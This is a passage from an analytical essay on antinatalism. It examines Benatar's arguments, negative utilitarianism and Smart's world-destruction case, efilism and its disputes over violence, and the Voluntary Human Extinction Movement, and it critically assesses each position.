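Benatar has a fallback argument that does not require most lives to be bad. He argues that any child might suffer terribly, so parents play "Russian Roulette" with someone else's life. Smilansky notes that people accept considerable risks all the time, but Benatar replies that they accept those risks for themselves, whereas parents impose them on a child. He makes a similar point about the hope that technology will one day abolish suffering. For hundreds of thousands of years, people had children knowing that any amputation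 would be done without anaesthetic. He doubts that the invention of anaesthesia could have justified all those births.

This is a good reason for parents to take foreseeable risks seriously. It makes every birth wrong only if no chance of a good life can justify any chance of a terrible one. Most people do not accept that principle for the children they already have. For example, they drive a child to a party despite a small risk of a fatal crash, when the only benefit is some fun. Benatar can reply that a living child would miss the party and an unconceived child would miss nothing, but that reply relies on the asymmetry again.

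### The harm that humans do

The misanthropic argument concerns the harm that new people do to others. Eulogies for Everyone's *The Cradle* sets it out as follows. There is a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of pain, suffering and death. Humans are such a species, because of what they do to one another, to other animals and to the environment. We therefore have a presumptive duty not to create more humans.

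The argument would apply even if every human life were delightful for the person living it. It is also more limited than Benatar's other arguments, because a presumptive duty can give way to stronger considerations. A couple who expect their child to eat no meat and to become a vet could reasonably say that humanity's record is poor evidence about what this child will do. Benatar could answer that most parents overestimate their children, and that even kind people usually support harmful industries. The argument is therefore strongest against people who expect their children to live much as others do.

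If humans do so much damage that we shouldn't create more of them, Benatar has to explain why we shouldn't also kill the ones who already exist.

### Dying out without killing

Benatar relies here on living people's interest in continuing to live, an interest that people who might be born lack. He also rejects coercion. Some critics say that his view would justify laws against having children, since nobody has a right to harm others. Drawing on the debate about abortion, Benatar replies that it may be wrong for the state to ban an act if reasonable people disagree about whether it does serious harm. Harman agrees with this reply, though it protects parents only as long as reasonable people disagree.

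Benatar therefore wants humanity to end through people choosing not to have children, and he would prefer this to happen gradually. In the Farsight interview he says that the last people would probably be miserable, with no younger generation to follow them. He doesn't think this justifies having more children, and he compares doing so to a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation creates new people who will suffer so that it doesn't have to be the last.

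A gradual decline could involve a smaller version of the same scheme. If each generation were half the size of the one before, all the later generations together would have about as many people as the first (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1). On Benatar's view, each of those people would be seriously harmed by being born. If couples had some of these children on purpose so that the old were not abandoned, Benatar would have to show that this prevented more suffering than it caused. He would not have to show this if the decline were gradual only because some couples ignored his advice.

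Benatar would also like other sentient creatures to stop coming into existence. Unlike efilists, he does not conclude that anyone should bring this about by force.

### Does antinatalism imply promortalism?

The asymmetry may seem to count in favour of death as well as against birth. In *Better No Longer to Be*, McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett argue that anyone who accepts Benatar's case must also accept promortalism. They reason that when someone dies, the absence of further pain is good and the absence of further pleasure is not bad.

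Benatar replies that death deprives a person who was alive and would have enjoyed those pleasures. Followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus deny that death harms the person who dies. But if they are right, Benatar says, then everyone, antinatalist or not, must accept that killing does not harm its victims. His reply succeeds, so the asymmetry alone does not imply promortalism.

The quality-of-life argument causes Benatar more trouble. Harman points out that he describes our lives as awful without claiming that the bad parts come early and the good parts late. If he is right, what lies ahead of most people is awful too. Sullivan-Bissett (2022) similarly argues in *Better to Return Whence We Came* that the human predicament, as Benatar describes it, is a fate worse than death.

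Benatar answers that a life can be bad overall and still have a good future. If a life has been worth −80 so far and has +20 to come, it was not worth starting but is worth continuing. He adds that a life may be worth continuing now because the worst of it is far off. This reply is weaker, because an estimate of what remains must include those later harms.

In *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, Leak (2026) grants both of Benatar's reasons for thinking that death is bad, one of which is that it deprives people of future goods. On that account, death is bad for someone whose remaining life would be worth +100 and good for someone whose remaining life would be worth −100. Benatar accepts that cheerfulness can improve a life, so a future worth −20 might gain 30 from a positive outlook and reach +10. But he thinks cheerfulness can do this only for lives just below zero. Since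 he also says that even the best lives are very poor, Leak concludes that nearly everyone must be too far below zero for cheerfulness to make up the difference.

Benatar's other reason is that death annihilates a person, which he considers bad even when death is the lesser evil. Similarly, destroying a great painting that is damaged beyond repair may be best but still regrettable. Leak replies that such regret does not change which outcome is better. Everyone also dies eventually, so each person is annihilated once, no matter when they die. Annihilation can count against an earlier death only if delaying it is valuable in itself.

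The philosopher Frances Kamm described a man who values delay in this way. He chooses to spend part of his life in a coma so that he will die later, although he gains no extra experiences. Leak answers with another of Kamm's cases, in which it is wiser to give up the delay for a life with slightly more good in it. If that is right, delay is worth too little to outweigh a future as bad as the one Benatar describes.

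Leak's argument works against the bleakest version of the quality-of-life argument. Benatar can escape it by saying that most lives are poor but worth continuing. He would then need the asymmetry, or the argument from risk, to show that those lives were not worth starting. Anyone with good reason to think that most people's lives are worth continuing also has reason to think that Benatar's description is too bleak.

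Leak makes a claim about what is good for people and does not say what anyone should do. Benatar thinks suicide is justified more often than most people believe, but denies that his arguments make it preferable for most people most of the time. He stresses the grief suicide causes, and someone who wrongly judges that life is not worth continuing cannot correct the mistake afterwards. Since even promortalists can oppose killing, his rejection of killing is more secure than his rejection of promortalism.

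### Consent, duty and manipulation

An antinatalist can avoid this problem by not claiming that life is bad. The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). She distinguishes between harming people to save them from something worse and harming them to give them an extra benefit. In her view, a rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm to save that person's life, but not to give the person a better memory, even if the benefit would outweigh the injury.

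Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops gold bars on an island as gifts. One of them breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be better off overall and still have a complaint, because he never agreed to the risk. Shiffrin compares this to having a child, since someone who does not exist is in no danger that being born could save them from. Parents impose burdens on their children, including eventual death, to give them benefits they did not need. Shiffrin concludes that having children is morally hazardous, but does not claim that it is always wrong.

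The islander, however, already had a life that the gold interrupted, and wishes about what should happen to his body. A child has neither before it exists, so parents do not override anyone's will by creating it. A defender can reply that the child will soon have a will and must live with the result. The argument depends on whether the need for consent applies to creating a person or only to acts that affect people who already exist. Even if the argument works, it shows that parents may wrong their children, not that a world without people would be better.

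Benatar reports that Gerald Harrison argues from duties instead. Harrison holds that a duty exists only if breaking it would wrong someone. Creating a child who suffers wrongs that child, but failing to create a happy child wrongs nobody, so the duty not to cause suffering has no opposing duty to outweigh it. Benatar asks why a duty should require a possible victim and not a possible beneficiary, and suspects that the answer is his own asymmetry. Harrison also needs to show that only a duty can justify imposing some suffering. Even if nobody has a duty to create happiness, a child's likely happiness might make it permissible to have the child.

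Häyry and Sukenick are antinatalists who want a simpler argument. They call the asymmetry "incomprehensible", the claim that all lives are poor "unconvincing" and the argument from consent "complicated". They argue that causing suffering is wrong unless some meaning redeems it, and that life has no cosmic purpose that could. They think having children can give nearly everyone's life a meaning, but only if adults instil the desire for children in the young before they can form their own ideas of happiness. Parents who do this, in their view, manipulate their children and so corrupt themselves.

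Many people who never wanted children lead lives they find meaningful, which suggests that meaning does not depend on this kind of upbringing. Parents can also raise children to regard parenthood as optional. Häyry and Sukenick could call the meaning in such lives merely personal, but they would then have to explain why personal meaning cannot redeem the suffering in a life. They offer their conclusion to readers who find their premises plausible, and they do not claim to have proved it to everyone.

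## Does putting suffering first mean ending all life, as efilists say?

Negative utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that give reducing suffering absolute or overriding priority over creating happiness. Benatar compares existing with never existing for one possible person at a time, whereas a negative utilitarian compares whole worlds. On the strictest version, only the amount of suffering in a world matters. An empty world contains none, so no other world can be better. Efilism, an offshoot of antinatalism that began online, holds that all sentient life should end, and its supporters reason in much the same way.

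### From Popper's remarks to Smart's ruler

The idea of putting suffering first began as advice about politics. In notes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper suggested replacing the goal of the greatest happiness of the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He thought ethical demands are clearer in a negative form. He paired this principle with two others, roughly to tolerate the tolerant and to allow no tyranny.

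In 1958 R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism*, asked what would follow if someone took the demand to reduce suffering as the basic principle of ethics. His argument has five steps:

1. A ruler controls a weapon that can kill every human instantly and painlessly.
2. If the ruler doesn't use it, the people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die naturally.
3. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering.
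4. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler has a duty to use it.
5. Using it would in fact be wicked, so reducing suffering cannot be all that matters.

Smart thought the theory was wrong about killing in general, not only in this fanciful case. On negative utilitarian grounds, a painless murder benefits the victim, and the victim's friends have no good reason to mourn. Murder might still make society chaotic and miserable, but the state could prevent that by licensing killings. Even a slightly painful killing could be justified, because the pain of a brief stabbing would usually be less than the pain of the toothaches and illnesses most people have ahead of them.

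Popper could reply that a ruler who kills everyone is a tyrant. Smart answered that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and that if everyone were dead, no one would be left to suffer. This answer works only if tyranny is bad solely for its effects. Someone who thinks it wrong to override people's wishes, even for their own good, can still condemn the ruler. Smart added that a person who took negative utilitarianism seriously would let it override Popper's other principles. That is true only if reducing suffering has absolute priority, which Popper had not claimed.

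Smart conceded that the negative principle has some advantages in politics, since people agree more easily on what is bad than on what is good. A parliament can agree to fight cholera without agreeing on what makes life worthwhile. But a principle that is good for choosing policies isn't necessarily good for deciding whether people should exist at all.

### How the two theories score the same world

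Imagine a million people whose lives each contain 10 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering. A classical utilitarian subtracts the suffering from the happiness, which gives each life a value of 9 and the population a value of 9 million. An empty world has a value of 0, so the populated world is much better.

A strict negative utilitarian counts only suffering. If a million people each have 10 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, each life has a value of −1 and the population has a value of −1 million, so an empty world is better. If each person had 10,000 units of happiness instead, the classical utilitarian total would rise to 9,999 million, but the negative utilitarian total would still be −1 million.

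Many people who put suffering first do not go this far. Toby Ord, a philosopher who rejects negative utilitarianism, distinguishes four versions of it, and Niall Liszt explains in Eulogies for Everyone's *The World* (2026) what each implies about extinction. "Lexical" here refers to the way a dictionary orders words, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Applied to the million people, the four versions give these results:

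| Version | How it weighs suffering | Is the empty world better? |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute** | Only suffering counts | Yes |
| **Lexical** | Happiness counts, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering | Yes |
| **Lexical threshold** | No amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain severity | Only if some of the suffering is that severe |
| **Weak** | Each unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness | Only if *w* is greater than 10 |

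On the weak version, each life is worth 10 − *w*. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness (*w* = 3), each life is worth 7 and the population is well worth having. Like Parfit, a weak negative utilitarian therefore needs a forecast of how much happiness and suffering the future will contain.

The lexical threshold version may be the most appealing of the four. Eulogies for Everyone reports that the philosopher Roger Crisp thinks it "not unreasonable" to believe that no amount of good could counterbalance an hour of torture. He uses this idea to ask whether we should deflect an asteroid that would end all life on Earth, though he does not claim that extinction would be good.

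In practice, this version is close to the strict ones. In a world of eight billion people, someone is almost certainly suffering as badly as a torture victim, so this version implies that an empty world would be better, whatever everyone else's lives were like. The threshold also has to be somewhere, so if we made the torture very slightly milder again and again, at some step the pain would change from something no amount of happiness could outweigh to something a large amount could. It's hard to believe that such a small difference in pain could matter so much.

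Some academics have supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian*, a reply to Ord, cites J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", and Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who placed themselves in the negative utilitarian family. Yet Arrhenius and Bykvist endorsed the objection that the strict theory would require killing everyone. Philosophers can evidently give suffering special weight and still find Smart's conclusion unacceptable.

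### Does classical utilitarianism avoid the problem?

Smart thought classical utilitarianism handled his case better, because a classical utilitarian can point to the happiness the ruler would destroy. In *The world destruction argument* (2019), the philosopher Simon Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism has the same kind of problem.

Suppose the ruler could painlessly kill the million people and replace them with a million new beings whose lives each contained 20 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. Each new life would be worth 18 instead of 9, so on the classical theory the ruler should kill and replace everyone. On the negative theory this would be wrong, since total suffering would rise from 1 million units to 2 million. If the ruler could instead kill everyone and replace nobody, a strict negative utilitarian would still prefer that. Dale Jamieson described a similar objection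 to classical utilitarianism in 1984, but philosophers have seldom mentioned it since, though they have kept citing Smart's.

Knutsson compares five cases. Two are problems for negative utilitarians:

- Someone could painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth.
- The world has become a paradise with a trace of mild suffering left in it, and someone could painlessly kill everyone there.

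The other three are problems for classical utilitarians:

- The future will contain more suffering than happiness if life continues, and someone could painlessly end it.
- Someone could kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines.
- The world has become a paradise with no suffering at all, and someone could kill everyone there to make room for an even happier population.

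The last of these is at least as disturbing as Smart's case, because the victims have nothing to escape from.

A classical utilitarian might say that their theory would justify killing in fewer situations. Knutsson answers that nobody has explained how to count possible situations. He also argues that killing to prevent something bad generally seems less objectionable than killing to create something good, and gives the examples of ending an injured animal's pain and shooting someone who is about to commit murder. But the injured animal is better off dead and the would-be murderer threatens others, while the ruler in Smart's case would kill healthy people who threaten nobody and want to live.

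Knutsson also defends a more radical reply, that positive well-being doesn't exist. When he examines his own experiences, including major accomplishments, he finds relief but nothing above neutral. If he is right about everyone, the 10 units of happiness in the example don't exist, and both theories give each life a value of −1. His view resembles Schopenhauer's view of pleasure, and Hartmann's example of unexpected music counts against both. Knutsson accepts that other people describe their experiences differently and says he is unsure what more he can say to them. His introspection is weak evidence about what other people feel.

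Knutsson's main argument doesn't depend on that claim, and it succeeds against the people he aims it at. Someone choosing between the two kinds of utilitarianism should not pick the classical kind merely because the negative kind could require killing everyone. But he does not show that either theory is acceptable. Anyone who thinks it wrong to kill people even when doing so would improve the total has a reason to reject both.

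He also sets aside a different objection, which is about how the theory ranks worlds rather than about killing. Suppose the million people died out peacefully, without anyone killing or coercing them. On the strict theory, the world would still have become better, even though their lives contained ten times as much happiness as suffering. Many people would reject that too, and the replacement cases don't make it easier to accept.

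### Ways to put suffering first without ending the world

Someone who cares above all about suffering can revise the theory to give suffering a weaker priority. An empty world is then no longer automatically better. But enough happiness for some people can then outweigh terrible suffering for others, which many people drawn to negative utilitarianism hoped to deny.

Someone can also put suffering first but accept, as most pro-extinctionists do, that nobody may kill to bring about an empty world. This limit is an addition to the theory, because the aim of minimising suffering doesn't give anyone a right not to be killed painlessly. Adding one isn't odd, since most people believe in several moral principles, but a person who does so is no longer purely a negative utilitarian.

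In *Exit Duty Generator*, Matti Häyry (2023) tries to make the limit part of the theory by replacing suffering with the frustration of needs. According to the longer abstract in a forum post, *Exit Duty Generator by Matti Häyry*, people have a need to avoid suffering and a need not to have their autonomy "dwarfed". If reducing the frustration of some people's needs would increase that of others, Häyry calls for a fuller ethical analysis before anyone acts. Smart's ruler would override everyone's autonomy, so Häyry can object without adding a separate principle. But he must explain why a painless death frustrates a need when the victim never feels the frustration and no longer exists to have the need. If he says that it does, his theory is about more than how people experience their lives.

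Some utilitarians reply that people produce the best results when they follow firm moral rules instead of calculating the consequences in each case, so a good person would never consider killing everyone. Knutsson finds this reply unsatisfactory for both kinds of utilitarianism. If killing everyone did produce the best result, it would still be the right act, and the good person's upbringing would only have stopped them from doing it.

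The need for cooperation is a more practical reason for restraint. People who want to reduce suffering need others' help to pass animal welfare laws or pay for research into pain, and they would lose that help by threatening a world that nearly everyone else wants to continue. This reason follows from the aim of reducing suffering and facts about how people respond, without an extra moral principle. It therefore doesn't apply in Smart's case, where a ruler with a perfect weapon needs nobody's help.

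Knutsson describes an unusual version of the argument that applies even to such a ruler. A very large universe may contain many beings who reason as the ruler does but have different values. If the ruler decides to override everyone else's values, that is some evidence that those beings will also override values they don't share, including the ruler's own. This gives the ruler a reason for restraint. The argument requires an unorthodox theory of rational choice, on which people should consider what their decisions indicate as well as what they cause.

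There are also reasons to expect that an attempt to end the world would increase suffering. A failed attempt would leave injured and grieving survivors in a ruined society. If only humans died, Knutsson notes, there would be more room for wild animals that suffer. Even if every sentient creature on Earth died, conscious beings might evolve again, as Hartmann warned. On the other side, human descendants might spread suffering to other planets. A negative utilitarian who is unsure which effect would be larger has no good case for doing something irreversible.

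Another way to end suffering would be to change the biology that causes it. BLTC Research's *Apocalypse Now?* discusses this "abolitionist" project, which resembles David Pearce's programme described earlier, as an alternative to blowing up the world. A strict negative utilitarian would give a world of joyful people who never suffered a value of zero, the same as an empty world. The choice between them would depend on how much suffering came before each, and biotechnology might take centuries while Smart's imaginary weapon would work instantly. In reality nobody has a painless weapon, so biotechnology looks far better, but a strict negative utilitarian would not prefer it for the joy it preserved.

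Finally, a negative utilitarian may be wrong about ethics. She might be 80% confident that only suffering matters and still think there is a 20% chance that killing people is a grave wrong, however painless it is. She can change her mind later if she refrains, but nobody could correct the mistake of killing everyone. This reason for restraint comes from outside her theory. If she weights each theory's stakes by her confidence in it, a theory on which suffering matters infinitely more than anything else will always outweigh the others, even if she gives it only a 1% chance of being true. Uncertainty therefore encourages caution only if she also limits how far one theory can outweigh the others.

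### Gary Mosher and the doctrine of efilism

Efilism began on YouTube, not in academic philosophy. Huertas García (2026), in *¿Efilismo o abiolismo?*, dates it to 2007 and names Gary Mosher as its founder. Mosher is a self-taught American philosopher who posts videos as "Inmendham". The name comes from "life" spelled backwards. Émile Torres reports in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* that Mosher liked the word partly because it sounds a little like "evil", a word he thinks fits his opponents.

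Mosher's case, as Huertas García reconstructs it, runs roughly as follows:

1. No intelligent designer made the universe, so life has no built-in purpose that could justify its costs.
2. Nothing could suffer until DNA appeared and made sentient creatures possible.
3. Evolution keeps those creatures chasing satisfactions that never last, so dissatisfaction is their normal state.
4. None of them consented to exist.
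5. Humans are the only animals able to understand all this, so they have a responsibility to bring it to an end.

Mosher sums up life as consumption, reproduction, addiction and parasitism. He calls on humanity to design a "graceful exit strategy" for life on Earth and says efilists have a duty to argue for it.

Huertas García, who shares the hope that all life will end, thinks Mosher's argument doesn't need its first step, atheism, because a designer might have made the world for a bad purpose, or for a good one that wasn't worth the pain. Atheism also gives little support to Mosher's conclusion, because people can enjoy a friendship or a meal without believing that the universe intended it.

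The second step leaves it unclear whether efilists object to life or to suffering. The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) quotes an efilist forum on Reddit that called DNA, together with the suffering of sentient creatures, "the greatest problem in the universe". Grass has DNA, but there is no good evidence that it suffers. If suffering is the problem, DNA matters only because it can lead to creatures that can suffer.

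The third step repeats Schopenhauer's account of desire and has the same weaknesses. The fifth step also needs more support. If the only doctor on an island discovers that everyone there is ill, she has a special responsibility to treat them. Mosher would have to show that no treatment could ever be good enough.

### From human births to all animals

Mosher complains that earlier antinatalists condemned only human procreation and overlooked nature, where he thinks the worst suffering occurs. He has a point about scale. Knutsson notes that many wild animals have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young. If a pair of fish produces 10,000 young and the population stays the same size, on average only two survive to breed. We don't know how many of the others can feel anything when they die, but if even a small share can, wild animals may account for most of the suffering on Earth.

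Judging how well animals live is much harder than counting deaths. Knutsson reports that two specialists rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They agreed that caged hens have terrible lives, scoring them −8 and −7, but disagreed about whether chickens raised for meat have good or bad lives overall, scoring them 3 and −8. If experts differ this much about a bird that farmers watch every day, nobody can be confident about the total for every wild animal. People could also prevent the suffering of future farm animals by no longer breeding them, without ending any other species.

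Extending antinatalism to animals would require force, because animals cannot consider the argument and decide not to breed, as people can. Humans could end animal life only by sterilising or killing animals without their consent. According to Eulogies for Everyone, Masahiro Morioka describes efilism as a call to stop humans and other sentient beings from reproducing. That would be a dying-extinction, but it would still be forced on animals.

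Huertas García argues that this conflicts with Mosher's complaint about consent. If it is wrong to bring a creature into existence because it cannot agree, it should also be wrong to sterilise or kill a creature that cannot agree. An efilist could answer that sterilising one frog prevents all its descendants from being born without their consent. But the efilist would then be committing some violations of consent to minimise the total, and the same reasoning would justify forcibly sterilising people.

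Huertas García gives up the argument from consent and proposes what he calls "abiolism", the view that all life should end, including bacteria. One of his reasons is that sentient creatures could evolve again from whatever survived. The mass extinction at the end of the Permian period destroyed between 81% and 96% of species, and creatures with an even greater capacity to suffer later evolved. This is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to end suffering by ending sentient life, and it makes the task look even less achievable.

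His other reason is that life can be bad without any suffering. When a virus bursts a bacterium, he says, the bacterium is left worse off whether or not it feels anything. Few people who became pessimists out of compassion will care much about harm to a bacterium. And if a bacterium can be worse off without feeling anything, it can presumably also be better off, for instance when it repairs its membrane. He would need to explain why the damage counts against life but the repair does not count in its favour.

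### The big red button

Efilists often discuss an imaginary "big red button" that would end all life, and Truthdig reports that they would press it without hesitation. The button would do what Smart's weapon does, but to animals as well as humans. Smart described his weapon to refute a theory, whereas efilists accept the conclusion that it should be used.

The imagined button works instantly, hurts nobody and leaves no survivors, so the example omits nearly everything that would make a real attempt terrible. Someone who says they would press it ranks an empty world above this one and thinks other people's wish to live doesn't matter enough to stop them. Their answer is not a reason to support an actual act of violence, which would cause pain and leave nearly all suffering in place.

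Torres quotes a leading advocate of efilism who said that almost anything would be justifiable if it ended suffering for good, even if the only method were agonising for every living creature. This follows from strict negative utilitarianism if the final agony is smaller than all the suffering it prevents, so a compassionate person who cares only about total suffering could accept it.

Other antinatalists refuse to press the button. On an online philosophy forum, a contributor called schopenhauer1 describes antinatalism as a passive and gentle philosophy and rejects negative utilitarianism when it leads to pressing the button. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, calls efilism "more human hubris", according to Eulogies for Everyone. He wants humans to die out so that other species can flourish, whereas efilists want those species to end as well.

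### Online spread and the dispute over force

Efilism has remained small. Baxter (2025), in *Was 'efilism' the extreme ideology behind the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing?*, reports that the main efilist forum on Reddit had more than 12,000 members before Reddit closed it after the clinic bombing in May 2025. Reddit's antinatalist forum had more than 230,000. Mosher has posted over 4,000 videos but had only about 14,400 YouTube followers. Torres estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred efilists. That estimate may be consistent with the efilist forum's membership, since people also join forums out of curiosity or to argue, but nobody has surveyed the members about their beliefs.

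Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, finds that efilism has existed almost entirely online, that most efilists gather around a few influencers, and that efilists disagree about violence. Their Reddit forum had rules against violent speech, though Pozzoli suspects the moderators were partly trying to satisfy Reddit. Several prominent efilists have excused violence or openly called for it, often against pregnant women and in extremely misogynistic terms. Huertas García mentions an open letter in which antinatalists condemned efilism and collected statements in which Mosher and his followers justified violence.

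The same disagreement appeared in the forums that replaced the old one. Baxter found that one stated that its philosophy did not encourage violence against others. Another called for suffering life to be "made extinct" as thoroughly and quickly as possible.

Mosher says his critics misunderstand him. On his website, quoted by Huertas García, he writes that "destroying all life" is "the wrong way to look at Efilism". He asks for compassion, knowledge and sober judgement, and says people who accept his philosophy may still live out their own lives. Huertas García could not establish whether Mosher wrote this before or after the bombing. Mosher also told the Long Beach Post, "I do not encourage or incite any social violence."

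His videos are less reassuring. In one that the newspaper quotes, he says that making a species extinct means killing a generation, and that the "end game will require some unpleasant activity". He adds that he doesn't prefer violence and isn't recommending it as a first option, partly because he couldn't carry it out. Brian Levin, who studies extremism, told the newspaper that Mosher "glorifies the very acts that he avoids".

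Mosher's statements are easier to reconcile if he objects to violence mainly when it doesn't work. The Long Beach Post reported that the day after the bombing he called it "really stupid and pointless" and complained that it had put the whole subject in jeopardy. Both objections are to the bombing's results, whereas an antinatalist who believes that nobody may kill a person who wants to live would object even if the results were good.

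## Why do some environmentalists want humans to die out?

Les Knight, a substitute teacher in Portland, Oregon, objects to the harm humans do to other creatures, whereas pessimists and efilists mostly object that life harms the creatures living it. Benatar's misanthropic argument also starts from human destructiveness, but he would like other animals to stop coming into existence too, while Knight wants them to flourish.

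### The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement

In the early 1970s Knight joined Zero Population Growth, an American group whose slogan was "Stop at two". He came to think that the slogan let couples feel good about doubling their environmental impact, he told Saracino (2019) in *To breed or not to breed. Making kin toward climate justice*. He had a vasectomy at 25. In 1991 he started a newsletter and gave the name Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, or VHEMT (pronounced "vehement"), to the view that people should stop having children altogether.

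In the first issue of VHEMT's *These EXIT Times* (1991), Knight explained the slogan "May we live long and die out." "May" expresses a wish, not a command, and "we" means everyone, not just other people. He meant "live long" literally, and rejected suicide because he thought people could do more good by living.

Volunteers promise only to have no more children, so a couple with six children can join. Knight urged men to have vasectomies instead of leaving contraception to women. He wrote that many volunteers also replant forests, give blood or work to reduce infant mortality. He saw no conflict between saving babies and phasing out humanity, since he believed every creature has a right to a long and healthy life, and that better health care and education lower birth rates.

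Nobody knows how many volunteers there are, because the movement keeps no membership list. Veix's *Live Long and Die Out* reports that the newsletter had reached about 600 of them by its third and last issue in 1994. Knight later moved everything to a website. Some of his followers, whom he calls "supporters", do not want extinction. They want people to stop having children only until the population is sustainable, and he told Grist (2010) that for some of them this might mean about a million people.

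Much of the newsletter is comic. A chart called the "Eco Depth Gauge" lists nine opinions, and readers go down it until they disagree. The first is that we should look after the planet "as we would any valuable tool", the seventh is that humanity should be phased out, and the last is that a quick annihilation is too good for us. In a later issue, 26 men entered a Valentine's Day contest to win a free vasectomy. Knight thought the subject would be unbearable without jokes, and he puts the chances of everyone volunteering at "slim and none". But he is serious about his position, and defended it in interviews for nearly thirty years.

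### Knight's case for extinction

Knight never set out his argument formally, but his newsletter and interviews contain these premises:

1. Other species and wild places matter for their own sake, not only because people enjoy them.
2. Humans are destroying other species so fast that the extinction of one species, ours, would save millions.
3. Neither greener living nor a smaller population would protect them for long.
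4. Wild nature would recover if humans were gone.
5. People can bring this about without harming anyone, by having no children.

He concludes that nobody today is justified in creating another human being.

Knight told Sylwester, in *Don't Save the Humans*, that wildlife deserves protection "for wildlife's sake". Many people would agree, but wildlife could matter for its own sake and still matter less than people do. Knight told Jarvis (1994), in *Live long and die out*, that Shakespeare's plays and Einstein's discoveries "can't hold a candle to a tiger". When Grist asked whether it would be a shame for human culture to disappear, he answered that "we wouldn't see it disappear".

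Knight holds an equivalence view about human extinction, on which nothing is lost once nobody is left to miss it. He holds a further-loss view about other species, on which their extinction is a loss beyond the deaths of their members. But if tigers died out, no tigers would be left to miss them either. Knight could reply that a tiger has a life of its own and an unread play does not. That would explain why tigers matter more than plays, but not why he treats tigers differently from humans, who also have lives of their own.

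The claim about damage is much stronger. There is little doubt that humans are destroying many species, though how many they will destroy is uncertain. But some people do far more of this damage than others. Knight told Gregory Dicum, a columnist in the NZ Herald, that the average Ethiopian uses 1/310 as much energy as the average American, so an American couple who stop at two children are like an Ethiopian couple who stop at 620. He meant this as an argument against American births. Yet on the same figures, an American who used as little energy as an Ethiopian would cut consumption by 99.7% without human extinction. Few Americans would accept such poverty, and energy use is only one measure of harm, but the comparison suggests that changing how people live could greatly reduce the damage.

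### Would fewer or greener humans be enough?

Knight thinks greener living is necessary but not enough, because "it's hard to tread lightly with 16 billion feet". This is only a reason to shrink the population. He wants extinction rather than a smaller population because even "one breeding couple" could put us back where we are now.

One couple could in principle repopulate the Earth. Going from two people to about eight billion takes 32 doublings, and a population that grows by 1% a year doubles about every 70 years, so this would take about 2,200 years. But a small population would not necessarily grow at that rate. Knight believes that birth rates fall as women gain equality. If he is right, a small population in which women could freely choose whether to have children might well stay small.

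He also told Dicum that, apart from a few tribal societies, humans have never lived sustainably, and that most people who live close to nature are a hand axe and a shotgun away from industrial life. The exceptions show that sustainable living is possible, so his worry must be that it won't last. That worry is serious, but it has to be weighed against everything good that humanity would give up by dying out.

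Veix also points out that if people are too selfish to share the planet, they are presumably too selfish to give up having children for its sake. Extinction would need wider agreement than the reforms Knight considers inadequate, since a few couples who kept having children could prevent it.

Knight can reasonably reply that each birth avoided helps, whatever other people do. But this answer makes the goal of extinction nearly irrelevant to what anyone should do now. Volunteers who want no humans and supporters who want a million would give the same advice for centuries. They would disagree only when very few people were left, and those people would know far more than we do about whether humans can live without ruining their surroundings.

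In Vice's *Extinction Is the Key to Survival*, Knight cited the abandoned land around Chernobyl and the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea as evidence that nature would recover, because wildlife has done well there despite radiation and landmines. These places show that many animals can thrive once people leave, but not that life on Earth would be safest in the long run without people. A post on the philosophy blog Delight Springs (2026) suggests that we may owe it to the future of life to stay and clean up our mess. Humans are also the only species that could deflect an asteroid, or carry other species elsewhere before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Someone who valued the biosphere above all else might therefore prefer a few million careful people to none.

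Knight's claim that nobody would be harmed is doubtful too. Veix imagined all births stopping when the world had about seven billion people. Sixty years later some 3.5 billion would remain, all at least 60 years old, and they might be unable to keep power stations and sewage works running. A slower decline would be easier on old people but would prolong the threat to endangered species. Knight admitted in the first newsletter that many species do not have enough time, so he also encouraged volunteers to restore habitats and lobby for environmental laws, even though he considers such reform insufficient.

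### The Gaia Liberation Front and the question of consent

The premises about nature do not rule out forced extinction. Someone who cared only about the biosphere could object that force would fail or would damage wildlife, but not that it would wrong people. Knight adds that killing people is immoral and that nobody should ever consider it as a way to improve life on Earth. He also calls it impractical. By his figures, about 405,000 people were born and 145,000 died on an average day in 1990, so a war or epidemic would have had to kill another 260,000 a day to stop the population growing.

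In a disclaimer in its first newsletter, the movement disowned anyone who sought human extinction by involuntary means. Knight also opposes compulsory birth control, and argues that governments and families already control women's fertility too much by denying them contraception. The movement's website says one should not press a magic button for human extinction, whereas efilists say they would press theirs.

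The Gaia Liberation Front also wanted humans gone for the sake of the Earth, but its 1994 statement endorsed involuntary extinction. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Euthanasia Timeline*, an entry about another antinatalist group, describes the Front as amorphous and more radical than VHEMT. Knight's second newsletter nevertheless included an interview with the Front's "spokesorganism", who used the name Geophilus. Publishing the interview did not necessarily mean Knight agreed with it, but it gave someone who rejected the need for consent access to readers who already shared Geophilus's other premises. The two groups' moral disagreement is about what people owe one another, so caring more or less about nature would not resolve it.

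### Todd May and Patricia MacCormack

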